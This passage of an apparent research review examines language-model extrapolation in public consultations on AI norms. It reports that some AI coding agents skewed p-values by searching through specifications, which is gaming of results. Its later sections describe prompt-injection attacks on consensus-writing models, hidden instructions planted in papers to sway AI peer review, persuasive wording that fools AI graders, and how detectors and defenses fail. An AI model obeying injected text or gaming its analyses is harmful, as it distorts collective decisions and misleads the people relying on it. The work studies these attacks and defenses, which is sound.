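Better models should narrow the range of results. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, the error rate fell from 50% for a Llama model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 37% with eight billion and 32% with 70 billion. The gains shrank as the models grew, but all three models are old by now. Cummins found no advantage for newer models, although his newest were small versions of GPT-5.

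Thomas and colleagues found mixed results for the more recent models they tested. In the peer-review task, none of the five most recent models gave a false effect under any usable configuration. In the food-diary task, GPT 5.5 gave one under five of its seven usable configurations, while Claude Opus 4.8, released a month later, gave none. Newer models may therefore stop giving false effects where the correct answer is clear but still give them where they have to estimate. Predicting how someone would rate a norm they never discussed seems more like estimating calories from a food diary.

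Using a more capable model also doesn't stop anyone from selecting results. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), two frontier models judged up to 99.5% of the analyses by AI agents to be methodologically sound, yet the agents' reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, mostly because the agents had searched through specifications. Each analysis could pass review on its own even though the set as a whole was skewed. Even with perfect predictions, the organizer could still choose the candidate statements and voting rule.

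Checking predictions against human ratings helps, but how much it helps depends on the sample size. Cummins chose the configuration that performed best on half of his participants, then tested it on the other half. In the 85-person study, the chosen configuration gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, where the human correlation was 0.165, but −0.02 in the second half, where the human correlation was 0.357. In the other study, which had 500 people, the correspondence fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. A consultation with 100 participants is much closer in size to the 85-person study, although it can collect several ratings from each participant.

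High accuracy on individual items doesn't guarantee correct conclusions either. Baumann and colleagues found cases in which a model scored 93% on labeling and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Choosing the most accurate model for each task lowered the overall risk by only about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false effects was around 10%, compared with 30–40% for human and model labels combined without statistical correction. Corrections lowered that rate but made the analyses miss many more real effects.

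An organizer could do the equivalent of collecting those 100 labels by asking a random sample of participants to rate the leading norms directly. This would be more useful than another accuracy test on example statements because it would measure support for the norms in contention. It wouldn't detect a good norm that the chosen configuration never produced or had already eliminated.

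## Participants who word their answers strategically

Just as organizers can try several versions and keep the one they like, a participant can draft several essays and submit the one most likely to help a favored norm, even if another draft describes their view better. Voters can also misreport their preferences on ordinary ballots, and social choice theorists have proved that no reasonable procedure completely removes the incentive to do so. It is much less clear how often participants could gain from doing this with essays.

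### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every rule for choosing one winner sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot. The theorem, which Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) restate in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, has these conditions:

- There are at least three alternatives, and each of them wins under some combination of ballots.
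- The rule is deterministic, so the same ballots always produce the same winner.
- No voter is a dictator, whose favorite wins whatever everyone else does.
- Voters may rank the alternatives in any order.

If a rule meets all four, then in at least one situation some voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. A rule is strategyproof if this can never happen.

The theorem doesn't show how common such situations are or whether a voter would recognize one. It also leaves some exceptions. A majority vote between two norms is strategyproof, and so is taking the median of people's preferred numbers if everyone wants the result to be as close as possible to their own. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) illustrates the median case with Francis Galton's contest to guess the weight of an ox. Under averaging, someone who thinks the group's estimate is too low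 can raise it by submitting an absurdly high number. Under the median this is pointless, because raising a guess that is already above the median doesn't change the result. An organizer could therefore safely use the median to decide how many months a chatbot keeps data, but most norms differ in more than one number.

Participants can still gain from strategic wording when they submit essays. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any deterministic procedure with at least three possible outcomes, whatever people submit to it. Unless one participant is a dictator, at least one person's best essay depends on what the others write. Randomness helps only a little. Fish and colleagues have GPT-4o draft statements with some randomness, so their process isn't deterministic, but Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of rules that each depend on one person's ballot or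 choose between only two options.

### What free text changes

Unlike a voter, who decides exactly what goes on the ballot, someone who writes an essay controls only the words, and the model infers the ratings. The most effective way to misreport one's views therefore depends on how the model interprets text. The same furious paragraph might lead one model to predict a 0 for a norm and another to predict a 3. The essay also affects every prediction about its author, so attacking one norm may lower the predicted ratings of similar norms the author likes. Participants also write their essays before most of the norms exist.

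In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) study a related problem, in which web pages compete to influence AI search results. They treat writing a text as equivalent to choosing one's reports directly, assuming that writers can express any reporting strategy in prose and that the position a model extracts from a text matches what the text would contribute to the summary. Either assumption could fail in a consultation. A participant may be unable to write an essay that produces the ratings they want. In the abortion pilot, GPT-4o wrote statements from summaries of the answers but predicted ratings from the full answers, so one essay could affect the statements and the ratings differently.

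Participants can also word their answers strategically without lying. Someone who cares about both privacy and convenience can truthfully write three paragraphs about either. A submitted ranking can be compared with the voter's one sincere ranking, but many different essays can honestly describe the same opinion.

The pilot's example ratings are more like votes than written answers are, so a participant who rated every example harshly might lower the predictions for similar norms without writing anything unusual.

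### Exaggerating opposition

Suppose three people rate norms X and Y, and the norm with the higher total wins. The last column shows what the model predicts after the third person writes an outraged essay about X.

| Participant | Y | X | Predicted rating of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 10 |

With accurate ratings, X wins by 13 to 12. If the third person, who finds X tolerable, expresses outrage at it, Y wins by 12 to 10. X wins a majority comparison 2–1 in both cases, because the third person already prefers Y and has only one vote.

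The Habermas Machine's rankings discourage this kind of overstatement. According to Tessler and colleagues, the developers of a predecessor tried methods that use strength of feeling, including one that considered only the least satisfied person. That method gives everyone nearly a veto. In the example, it would choose Y, whose lowest rating is 4, over X, whose lowest is 3. The first person could switch the choice to X by getting the model to predict a 2 for Y. The greedy rule has the same weakness when the slate has room for only one norm, since it also picks the norm with the highest minimum rating.

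Rankings limit the effect of exaggeration, but exaggeration can still work when there are three norms. The table shows how seven people rank norms X, Y and Z.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Y | X | Z |
| 1 | Y | Z | X |

X beats both Y and Z by 4–3, so it wins. Suppose the two people who rank Y first and X second both write outraged essays about X, and the model then predicts that they rank X last. Z now beats X by 5–2, Y still beats Z by 5–2, and X still beats Y by 4–3. Each norm loses to another, and the Schulze method resolves such a three-way cycle by disregarding the narrowest win, X's over Y, so Y wins. If only one of the two had exaggerated, X and Y would have tied for first.

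A ranking rule protects against participants overstating how strong their preferences are, but not against their giving a false order of preference, and outrage can produce both. But the rule also gives someone whom a norm would seriously harm no more influence than someone who mildly prefers an alternative.

### Hiding support

Proportional procedures create the opposite temptation. The table gives the true ratings of six people who are choosing a slate of two.

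| Participant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| q2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| q3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| q4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| q5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| q6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With accurate predictions, the greedy rule first picks A, whose third-highest rating is 6, compared with 4 for both B and C. It then sets aside q1, q2 and q3. It picks C second because the remaining three all rate C at 4 or more, while q4 rates B only 2.

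Now suppose q3 writes about A with so little enthusiasm that the model predicts a rating of 4. A still wins the first place, with a third-best rating of 5, but q4 leaves instead of q3. Among the remaining participants, q3, q5 and q6, the lowest rating is 4 for B, 1 for C and 0 for A. The slate is now A and B, both of which q3 likes.

*Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026) calls this free-riding and says that proportional rules encourage it. By hiding support for a norm that will win anyway, q3 keeps a claim on the second place. This leaves q4 worse off, with B instead of C. BJR does not protect q4, because the new slate satisfies BJR even with the true ratings.

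Whether q3 gains depends on how the slate is used. If both norms take effect, as they would if a company adopted them for its chatbot, q3 clearly gains from having B instead of C. If the slate only describes opinion, and each person cares only about the statement that fits them best, q3 gains nothing, because A is on both slates. Fish and colleagues designed BJR with this descriptive use in mind.

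Free-riding can also backfire. If q1, q2 and q3 all wrote as though they hated A, and the model predicted a 0 for each of them, A would not be on the slate under any tie-breaking rule.

Peters (2021) proved in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* that a better proportional rule won't solve the problem, at least when people approve or disapprove of each candidate. No rule can be proportional, strategyproof and weakly efficient when the slate has at least three places, there are more candidates than places, and the number of voters is a multiple of the number of places. Weak efficiency roughly means that the rule doesn't pick candidates nobody approves of over ones somebody does. The theorem doesn't cover slates of two, but q3's success shows that the greedy rule is vulnerable there as well.

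An organizer could remove the reason to free-ride by giving up proportionality and choosing the statements with the most approvals, but this lets a majority take every place. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2022) examines a compromise for elections where voters approve parties that compete for seats. It requires only that people who approve of no elected party can't gain by lying. Most common rules fail even this requirement, but a rule that maximizes the number of people who approve of at least one elected party meets it. Such a rule would protect honest people who end up with nothing, but it wouldn't stop someone in q3's position, who already has A, from lying.

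### Whether tone and style move the predictions

Both manipulations assume that a change of tone changes the prediction. The clearest evidence comes from a study of grading, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), in which language models scored solutions to problems. Some solutions contained persuasive language based on seven strategies inspired by Aristotle. Adding this language to a flawed solution, with no other change, often raised its score, and every model tested was vulnerable. Persuasion also overturned correct rankings when models compared two solutions, and combining strategies strengthened the effect.

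An extrapolator should take tone into account, because people who sound furious about a norm usually do dislike it. This differs from grading, where persuasion should be ignored because it has no bearing on whether a solution is correct. Instructing the extrapolator to disregard emotion would make exaggeration less effective, but it would also hide how strongly honest participants feel. The grading results suggest that style can influence a model's judgment, but they don't show how far an angry essay would move a predicted rating.

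Fluency may affect a model's predictions even when nobody is being strategic. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may misjudge people who have trouble expressing their views, and cite evidence that models may be less accurate for people who communicate most naturally in nonstandard English or another language. Hedging in a persona's description can change simulated survey answers, so a model might also predict more extreme views for a confident writer than for a cautious one with the same opinion.

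The effect of length is harder to guess. Participants in the abortion pilot wrote between 124 and 1,324 words each, so the model had far more information about some than others. A longer essay should make predictions more accurate, but it may not make them more favorable to what its author wants. Rewriting the pilot's published answers in an angrier or more hesitant tone, without changing the stated position, would test the effect of tone directly.

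### Finding a profitable wording

To free-ride safely, q3 had to know that A would win without their support and that B was competing with C for second place, and real participants rarely know this much.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark to test whether language models can find profitable false ballots when they do have this information. It contains 600 small elections with five voters and three to five alternatives, under five voting rules. A program tries every possible ballot for one voter and records which ones help. At least one false ballot helps in half the elections. The researchers haven't published results for language models yet, and they found no peer-reviewed study that measured the same ability.

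In the elections where manipulation was possible, a random valid ballot improved the result for the voter 22% of the time. The average gain was only 0.05 places in the voter's ranking, because many random ballots made the result worse, whereas the best ballot gained 1.26 places. A voter who misreports without understanding the situation therefore gains almost nothing on average. In earlier work, Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections and found that the voting rule also matters. With limited information, the networks learned to exploit the Borda count, which awards points by rank, more easily than instant-runoff voting.

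Essays make the task harder because a participant must predict the model's interpretation as well as other people's opinions. An AI assistant with access to the same model and prompt could help with both. It could write 50 versions of an essay, get the model's predicted ratings for each on a set of likely norms, and test the versions against simulated essays from other participants. This would cost little, but it would be least reliable in close contests, where small changes matter most, because the simulated participants would also have to be accurate.

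Repeated consultations would also give people practice at wording their answers strategically. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere input, and suggest that some participants may learn to manipulate it without understanding in theory how it works. They call for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system, to find out what rational strategic behavior would look like.

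### Coordinated and duplicate submissions

A campaign can often achieve more by sending many essays than by perfecting one. The best-documented example is the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and in 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted about 8.5 million of the fakes, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed to it. A college student who opposed the repeal used software to submit another 7.7 million under made-up names.

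The greedy rule effectively counts comments as votes, which a federal agency doesn't have to do. Suppose 100 sincere people take part in a consultation with five places, and a campaign adds 25 essays. That makes 125 participants, so each place represents 25. If the model predicts that all 25 campaign essays would give the same norm a 6, BJR guarantees at least one of them a statement with a predicted rating of 6. In general, a bloc needs *n*/(*k* − 1) essays to earn a place among *n* sincere participants on a slate of *k*. Larger slates represent minorities better, but they also let a bloc earn a place with fewer essays.

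The essays could also affect how the model writes candidate statements. If the campaign's summaries were a normal length, about ten of the 50 randomly drawn points used to group participants would come from its essays.

Fish and colleagues avoided much of this by choosing the sample themselves. A campaign can't easily insert 25 people into a sample of 100 that somebody else selects, but an open website lacks that protection. Removing duplicates would catch crude copying but could miss one opinion that a language model has rewritten in 25 styles. It would also discard submissions from people who sincerely endorse a form letter. The organizer needs to know whether 25 different people submitted the essays, which the text alone can't show.

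### When an assistant rewrites an opinion

Participants can also misreport their views by accident. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how language models affect the opinions they draft or polish. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna and eight models that anyone can download human-written texts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models either turned an argument into a social media post or improved an existing post, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

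The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) with a group of classifiers, which compared it with texts whose stance was known. They then subtracted the original's score from the new version's. In the main analysis they kept only posts whose new version stayed on the same side of the issue, since a user would probably notice a reversal.

All the models moved opinions in consistent directions. When Gemma 3, a Google model, polished posts, it shifted them toward "in favor" on every topic tested except atheism, where it shifted them toward "against". Results were broadly similar for the other models and for drafting, though the shift wasn't statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic.

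The opinions that models expressed directly only partly predicted these shifts, with a correlation of 0.41. The models expressed favorable opinions of atheism, for example, but tended to make posts about it less favorable. Testing an assistant's own views therefore wouldn't reliably show how it changes other people's.

The scores come from software rather than human readers, so a post may seem more supportive only because it is more polished and enthusiastic. But an extrapolator could make the same mistake. If an assistant turns "chatbots might be useful in schools" into an enthusiastic endorsement, the extrapolator will have no evidence of the writer's doubts.

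Shifts of this kind are directional errors, so they won't cancel out if many participants use the same assistant. Tsirtsis and colleagues also model what happens when people repeatedly read one another's edited posts. In the simplest version, an assistant turns an opinion *x* into

f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν,

where ν is the opinion toward which it pulls everyone and a smaller *m* means a stronger pull. Suppose *m* and ν are both 0.9 and everyone starts at 0.5. A single edit moves the expressed opinion to 0.54. If people then keep updating their views, with 20% of the weight on their original opinion and 80% on the edited posts they read, everyone ends up at about 0.61. A consultation that collects one essay per person involves only the single edit, but the participants may already have spent months reading edited posts about the topic.

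An organizer that built a writing assistant into its website would choose the direction of this shift. Tessler and colleagues suggest AI coaches that help participants articulate their views, partly to reduce the advantage of skilled writers, but warn that such coaching risks manipulation. A coach that only asked questions would probably do less damage than one that rewrote answers. The organizer could also keep the original text and use it for the predictions.

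### Methods that reward honesty

Some researchers have tried to design procedures in which honesty is the best strategy. Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Like a consultation, RLHF infers people's preferences from limited evidence and combines them, but people supply comparisons instead of essays.

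Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that under one existing method, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, this person exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about, and so gains influence over the features on which everyone else disagrees with them.

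Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that a strategyproof method, which gives participants no reason to answer strategically, must in effect follow one person's preferences or choose between two fixed options. With *k* participants, such a method achieves in the worst case at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, or 1% for 100 participants. The worst case requires people to be sharply opposed, so an ordinary consultation would probably lose less.

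They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each person values each feature of an answer, then takes the median across people for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it chooses the behavior that does best under the most pessimistic plausible values. Extreme claims have little effect on a median, as in Galton's contest.

The guarantee requires that the system be able to provide more of one feature without giving up any of another. But norms often conflict. For example, a chatbot that stores nothing about its users can't personalize much. The method also needs a lot of data. One term in the bound on its error is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of people and *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes, so keeping that term constant while doubling the number of people requires four times as many comparisons from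 each. Participants in the abortion pilot rated only five statements each.

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a mechanism in which people report how strongly they favor each answer and incur costs calculated to make honesty their best strategy. The idea comes from auctions, where a well-chosen payment rule gives bidders no reason to misstate what an item is worth to them. Charging citizens according to the opinions they express would be hard to defend in a public consultation, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many settings even for paid labelers.

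Neither of these methods assumes that anyone's preference is correct, so both could in principle apply to values. Truthful Text Summarization, which Jiang and colleagues propose for web pages, makes a stronger assumption. For each source, a model drafts a summary of all the other sources and divides it into separate claims. It then determines whether each source supports or contradicts each claim. A source earns points when its position on a claim matches other sources' positions on the same claim, and loses points when it matches their positions on different claims, so a source that supports everything gains nothing. The system drops low-scoring sources and writes the final summary from the rest.

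Jiang and colleagues prove that honest reporting maximizes a source's expected score if every claim is either true or false and careful sources receive some evidence about which it is. These assumptions are reasonable for a claim about a museum's opening hours but fail for a norm such as "chatbots should delete conversations after a month", on which people can disagree without anyone being mistaken.

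Suppose most participants support the same half of the claims and reject the other half. Someone who shares their views agrees with them on every claim and, by chance, on about half of the mismatched pairs, so they score about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A sincere dissenter who takes the opposite position on every claim scores about 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the system would probably exclude them. A coordinated bloc would score much higher than the dissenter because its members agree with one another. The proof doesn't cover such blocs because it assumes that sources make their errors independently.

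The method might still help with factual claims in submissions, such as whether a chatbot kept data a user had deleted, if the organizer handled them separately from opinions about what chatbots should do.

Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing participants the model's predictions and letting them correct mistakes. This would help people whom the model has misunderstood and make a participant's wording matter less. But it would also make it easier for q3 to hide support for A, since q3 could change the predicted 6 to a 4.

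## Instructions hidden in participants' submissions

A participant can try prompt injection, telling the model directly what to do instead of wording an opinion to influence its predictions. If this works, the participant controls part of the extrapolator, which is closer to capture than strategic wording is.

### Why a model can confuse opinions with instructions

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how developers build applications on language models. The developer writes a prompt that describes a task, such as summarizing a passage, and the application appends the user's text. The model receives both as one continuous string, so it may follow an instruction in the user's text. Some applications put special markers around that text, but these don't guarantee that the model will treat only the developer's part as instructions.

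Jacob and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone tries to make a model produce harmful content despite its safety training. An injected instruction can be as harmless as a request for a statement in favor of a sugar tax, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not help.

A strongly worded opinion differs from an injected instruction. If a participant writes that storing conversations is an outrage, that is evidence of how they would rate norms about storage. An injected instruction concerns the model's own task, such as what the final statement should contain or whose opinions to disregard, and the extrapolator should not act on it.

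It isn't always clear whether a participant is arguing a point or trying to instruct the model. Someone who cites a poll and adds that the group's statement should reflect it may just be arguing. The distinction is even harder to draw in consultations on AI norms, because sincere answers consist largely of instructions for AI systems. A participant may, for example, want chatbots to disregard what a user told them earlier.

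### Reading opinions separately or together

What an injected instruction can affect depends on what else is in the prompt. Fish and colleagues' prediction prompt contains only one participant's answers, so an instruction there can directly affect only that person's predicted ratings, though this can still change the slate. In the original six-person example, p4 rates A at 2, B at 5 and C at 4, and accurate predictions give a slate of A and C. If p4 gets the model to predict a 0 for C, A still wins the first place, but the lowest rating among p4, p5 and p6 is then 0 for C, 1 for A and 2 for B, so B replaces C. A well-judged essay could have the same effect. The injection is a more reliable way for p4 to cast a false ballot, but it doesn't give p4 any extra ballots.

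The drafting step is more exposed to injected instructions because the model reads several people's opinions together. In Fish and colleagues' method, an instruction would first have to survive the summary of the participant's answers. It could then affect only statements written for groups that include that participant, and those statements would still need high predicted ratings from other people, whose answers the participant can't change. The Habermas Machine drafts every candidate statement from a prompt that contains everyone's opinions, so one injected instruction could affect all of them. Its simulated election might then have no unaffected candidate to choose, although participants who vote on the result could still reject it.

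An organizer who tried to save money by predicting many participants' ratings in a single prompt would lose the protection of reading them separately.

### One attacker in a group of about five

The main evidence comes from *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026). The paper replays the Habermas Machine's 2023 UK experiment in the laboratory to test whether one injected text could change the direction of a group's statement.

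They used 301 yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to build more nuclear power stations. They reserved 62 for testing and used the other 239 to develop defenses. Each prompt contained three to six opinions. A small language model, which was 98% accurate on texts it hadn't seen, labeled each opinion as agreeing (+1), disagreeing (−1) or ambiguous (0). The average of these labels was the group's balance.

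The researchers then made copies of each prompt and replaced one opinion with an injected text. The texts argued for or against the policy and fell into five rhetorical types: direct commands, claims that agreement is impossible, emotional appeals, invented expert endorsements and invented statistics. Three small models, LLaMA 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and the Swiss model Apertus 8B, wrote statements with and without the injected text. The researchers mainly measured the share of statements that kept their direction after the injection.

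Even without an attack, 56–63% of the three models' statements and 56% of the Habermas Machine's own didn't match the group's balance. Such a mismatch can be reasonable, since a statement that seeks common ground in a group split three to two may take neither side. But Gudiño and colleagues excluded the mismatched statements from the test, so the results describe fewer than half of the statements the models would normally write.

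All three models were vulnerable, and the injected texts did the most damage when opinions were evenly balanced. When the group leaned one way, texts arguing the opposite were the most effective. Statements on education, green policies, and environmental and consumption rules changed more easily than those on public spending, taxation, institutions and infrastructure. Direct commands and claims that agreement is impossible tended to work best, though results varied widely within each rhetorical type.

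The researchers also used the 2024 manifestos of UK parties to work out who would benefit from each change. In groups with lopsided opinions, attacks succeeded more often when they moved the statement toward the positions of the Conservatives and Reform UK than toward those of left-wing parties such as the Greens and the Scottish National Party. One might expect the opposite from models that give left-leaning answers to questionnaires. But the parties took positions on different sets of questions, so differences between topics may explain part of the gap.

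### Updated figures from seven models

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, October 2026), extended the test to seven small models and 35,521 pairs of statements. The added models include Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS 20B. The thesis also replaced the average with a majority rule that counts a group as ambiguous if it has no clear majority.

| Injected text | Statement without the attack | Share that moved to the attacker's side |
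|---|---|---|
| For the policy | Ambiguous | 79.2% |
| For the policy | Against the policy | 58% |
| Against the policy | Ambiguous | 49.2% |
| Against the policy | For the policy | 35.3% |

Every model was more vulnerable when the original statement was ambiguous, and nearly all showed the same party difference. Gudiño-Rosero's explanation is that the models have trouble separating what participants wrote from their own instructions. This is more convincing than the earlier paper's suggestion that rational-sounding arguments work better than emotional ones, since a command is hardly an argument.

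These percentages probably overstate the effect of injection, because each injected text replaced a genuine opinion as well as arguing for a side. Suppose three people support a policy and two oppose it. If a text against the policy replaces one supporter's opinion, the group is split three to two against. A model that treated the text as an ordinary opinion would be right to change the statement's direction. An evenly divided group is even easier to tip. But in a unanimous group of five, one replacement leaves four supporters, so a reversal would show that the text had more than one person's influence. A control that replaced the same opinion with a sincere one on the attacker's side would separate the two effects.

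It is also uncertain how the results apply to larger consultations. The attacker supplied between a sixth and a third of the opinions in these groups. An ordinary opinion would carry little weight among a hundred others, but a command that the model follows might work as well in a long prompt as in a short one.

### Three layers of defense

Both versions of the research tested a defense with three layers. The first layer screens each submission with GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an OpenAI model that checks text against a written policy, and replaces suspected injections with a note that the opinion has been deleted. The model flagged 99.31% of the injected texts and none of the genuine opinions.

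The second layer converts each remaining opinion into a label (agree, disagree or ambiguous) and a short list of reasons written by another language model. The model that drafts the statement receives only the label and the reasons, not the participant's wording. The conversion can lose nuance or introduce reasons that the participant never gave. The model that writes the list still reads the original text, so an injected instruction could influence it.

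For the third layer, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which it produces several answers and learns to favor those that score well. They rewarded it for listing each participant's position, counting the positions and then writing a statement that matched the result. They also rewarded statements that stayed close in meaning to the one written without an attack.

Gudiño-Rosero measured how each layer changed the results for LLaMA 3.1 8B. A move to or from an ambiguous statement counts here as a change of direction.

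| Defense | Statements that changed direction under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detection | 47.7% |
| Detection and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detection, structured opinions and training | 20.2% |

Detection removed nearly all the injected texts but reduced the changes by only about ten percentage points, so most of the remaining changes must have had another cause. One likely cause is that each injected text had replaced a genuine opinion, so deleting it still left the group one person short. LLaMA also often misjudged the balance of opinion in a group even without an attack. Training helped most because it made the model better at counting positions, so much of the improvement from 57.9% to 20.2% seems to come from better ordinary accuracy rather than greater resistance to injected instructions.

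When the researchers gave a model a calculator to count the positions instead of training it, the share fell to 29.6%. Two existing techniques for training models to resist injections did much worse, at 46–47%. This suggests a way to reduce the problem without training the model. Once software has labeled every opinion, an ordinary program can count the labels and give the drafting model the majority position.

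### Where the defense failed

In the February tests, the full defense stopped all attacks that tried to reverse a clear majority. When statements from groups with a clear leaning changed, they usually became ambiguous instead of switching sides. Evenly divided groups remained the main problem, because the model often turned their ambiguous statements into clear agreement or disagreement.

The thesis reports better results for these groups. More than 75% of ambiguous statements stayed ambiguous under attack, but 27–29% of statements that had opposed a policy became ambiguous, and 21.1% of ambiguous statements moved toward agreement even when the injected text argued against the policy. The researchers had left ambiguous cases out of training because these cases made the rewards unstable, which may be one reason the model still handled them poorly.

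According to the thesis, the defense also changed statements in about 15% of cases when nobody was attacking. In the February version, the share was below 20% for most balances of opinion but reached roughly 55–80% in groups whose average opinion was near −0.5, such as three opponents and one supporter. An organizer who expected few attacks might therefore distort more statements by using the defense than by doing without it.

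Training a model to match the majority also changes the statement's purpose. A group split three to two would get a statement siding with the three, when it might have preferred a compromise. The labels also require a yes/no question. Participants who write freely about how chatbots should handle personal data have no single proposal to agree or disagree with, so the second and third layers would need a different design.

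### What a detector would delete

The near-perfect detection rate comes from favorable conditions. The 10,926 injected texts were variations on at most 40 templates that the researchers wrote themselves. The test also included only 753 genuine opinions. The detector flagged none of them, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.4%, which would mean deleting as many as 40 sincere submissions in a consultation with 10,000.

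Jacob and colleagues tested detectors on a wider mix of tasks and attacks. With false alarms limited to 0.1% of harmless texts, their own detector caught 65.3% of the injections and a prominent earlier one caught 9.4%. These results show how much a detection rate can depend on the test material and on how many false alarms the organizer will accept. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is newer than these detectors and may do better on the same tests. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and adapt their texts to get past it.

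The written policy is a bigger problem for consultations on AI norms because it forbids participants to mention AI or say how the AI should behave. This works for questions about nuclear power, but a detector that applied the rule literally would flag almost every sincere answer about chatbots. The organizer would have to rewrite the policy to distinguish instructions for chatbots in general from instructions for the model reading the submission, and nobody seems to have tested such a policy.

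A detector also gives the organizer another way to exclude opinions. The policy bans attempts to disrupt or bias the consensus process, and an organizer could stretch that ban to cover a well-organized campaign or an unusually forceful critic. Marking deleted opinions, as the researchers did, at least allows a person to review them and restore the sincere ones.

### Hidden text in scientific papers

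There seems to be no documented case of prompt injection in a real public consultation. The best-documented attempts in a comparable setting come from peer review, in which scientists assess one another's papers before publication. Some reviewers give the papers to a chatbot, and some authors have tried to exploit this by hiding instructions in their papers.

In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 papers on a public preprint server with instructions in white or tiny text, which a person would overlook but a model would read. Ten asked for a favorable review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three supplied an outline that praised the paper and listed only trivial weaknesses. Lin considers 18 a lower bound, because authors could remove the text before making a paper public.

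Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke rules against using AI. Lin rejects this explanation because all the instructions favored the authors, while a real trap could have asked for something neutral. *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, November 2026) reported that the publisher Taylor & Francis had retracted a paper after its authors confirmed inserting such instructions.

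Evidence on whether the instructions work is mixed. Lin cites experiments in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but he found no effect when he asked a model for critical comments. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of an instruction from a real paper. The model still mentioned weaknesses, and it had given the paper a very high rating even without the instruction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. They conclude that manipulation can change a model's scores in controlled tests, but caution that this doesn't establish an effect on publication decisions.

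Consultations differ from peer review in two ways. First, an organizer can collect answers as plain text, which prevents participants from hiding instructions in white type. But an attacker may not need to hide them if no person reads the submissions. Second, most participants in a consultation have much less at stake than an author who wants a paper accepted, though a company or campaign group that cares about the resulting norms might have more.

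### Whether newer models resist better

The consensus experiments did not include the strongest models available, and there seems to be no comparable test of those models. Some evidence comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which in 2026 hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, telling chatbots to include certain phrases in their reviews. According to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026), this exposed hundreds of reviewers. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that the conference caught about 2% of authors, who had to review other submissions, and rejected their own papers.

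Chatbots in use in 2026 therefore still followed some hidden instructions. But inserting a harmless phrase departs much less from the task than writing a dishonest review, so a model might insert the phrase but refuse to write the review. The traps also don't show how often chatbots ignored the instructions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports from an anonymous survey that 22.5% of ICML reviewers under a complete ban had used a language model. This is far more than 2%, but some of them may have used it without uploading the paper, or removed the phrases afterward.

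Masnick and Moody's *prompt injection*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, describes lawyers' informal experiments with hidden instructions in legal documents. Here too, some models noticed the instructions and pointed them out, while others didn't.

Even if a model resisted hidden instructions better, people could still influence it by other means. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that just rewording a paper's abstract raised ratings by 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The rewording took about five minutes and cost a dollar. It added no instruction, so a prompt-injection detector would have nothing to find. A participant could likewise exaggerate while appearing sincere.

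## Fixing and publishing the models and prompts in advance

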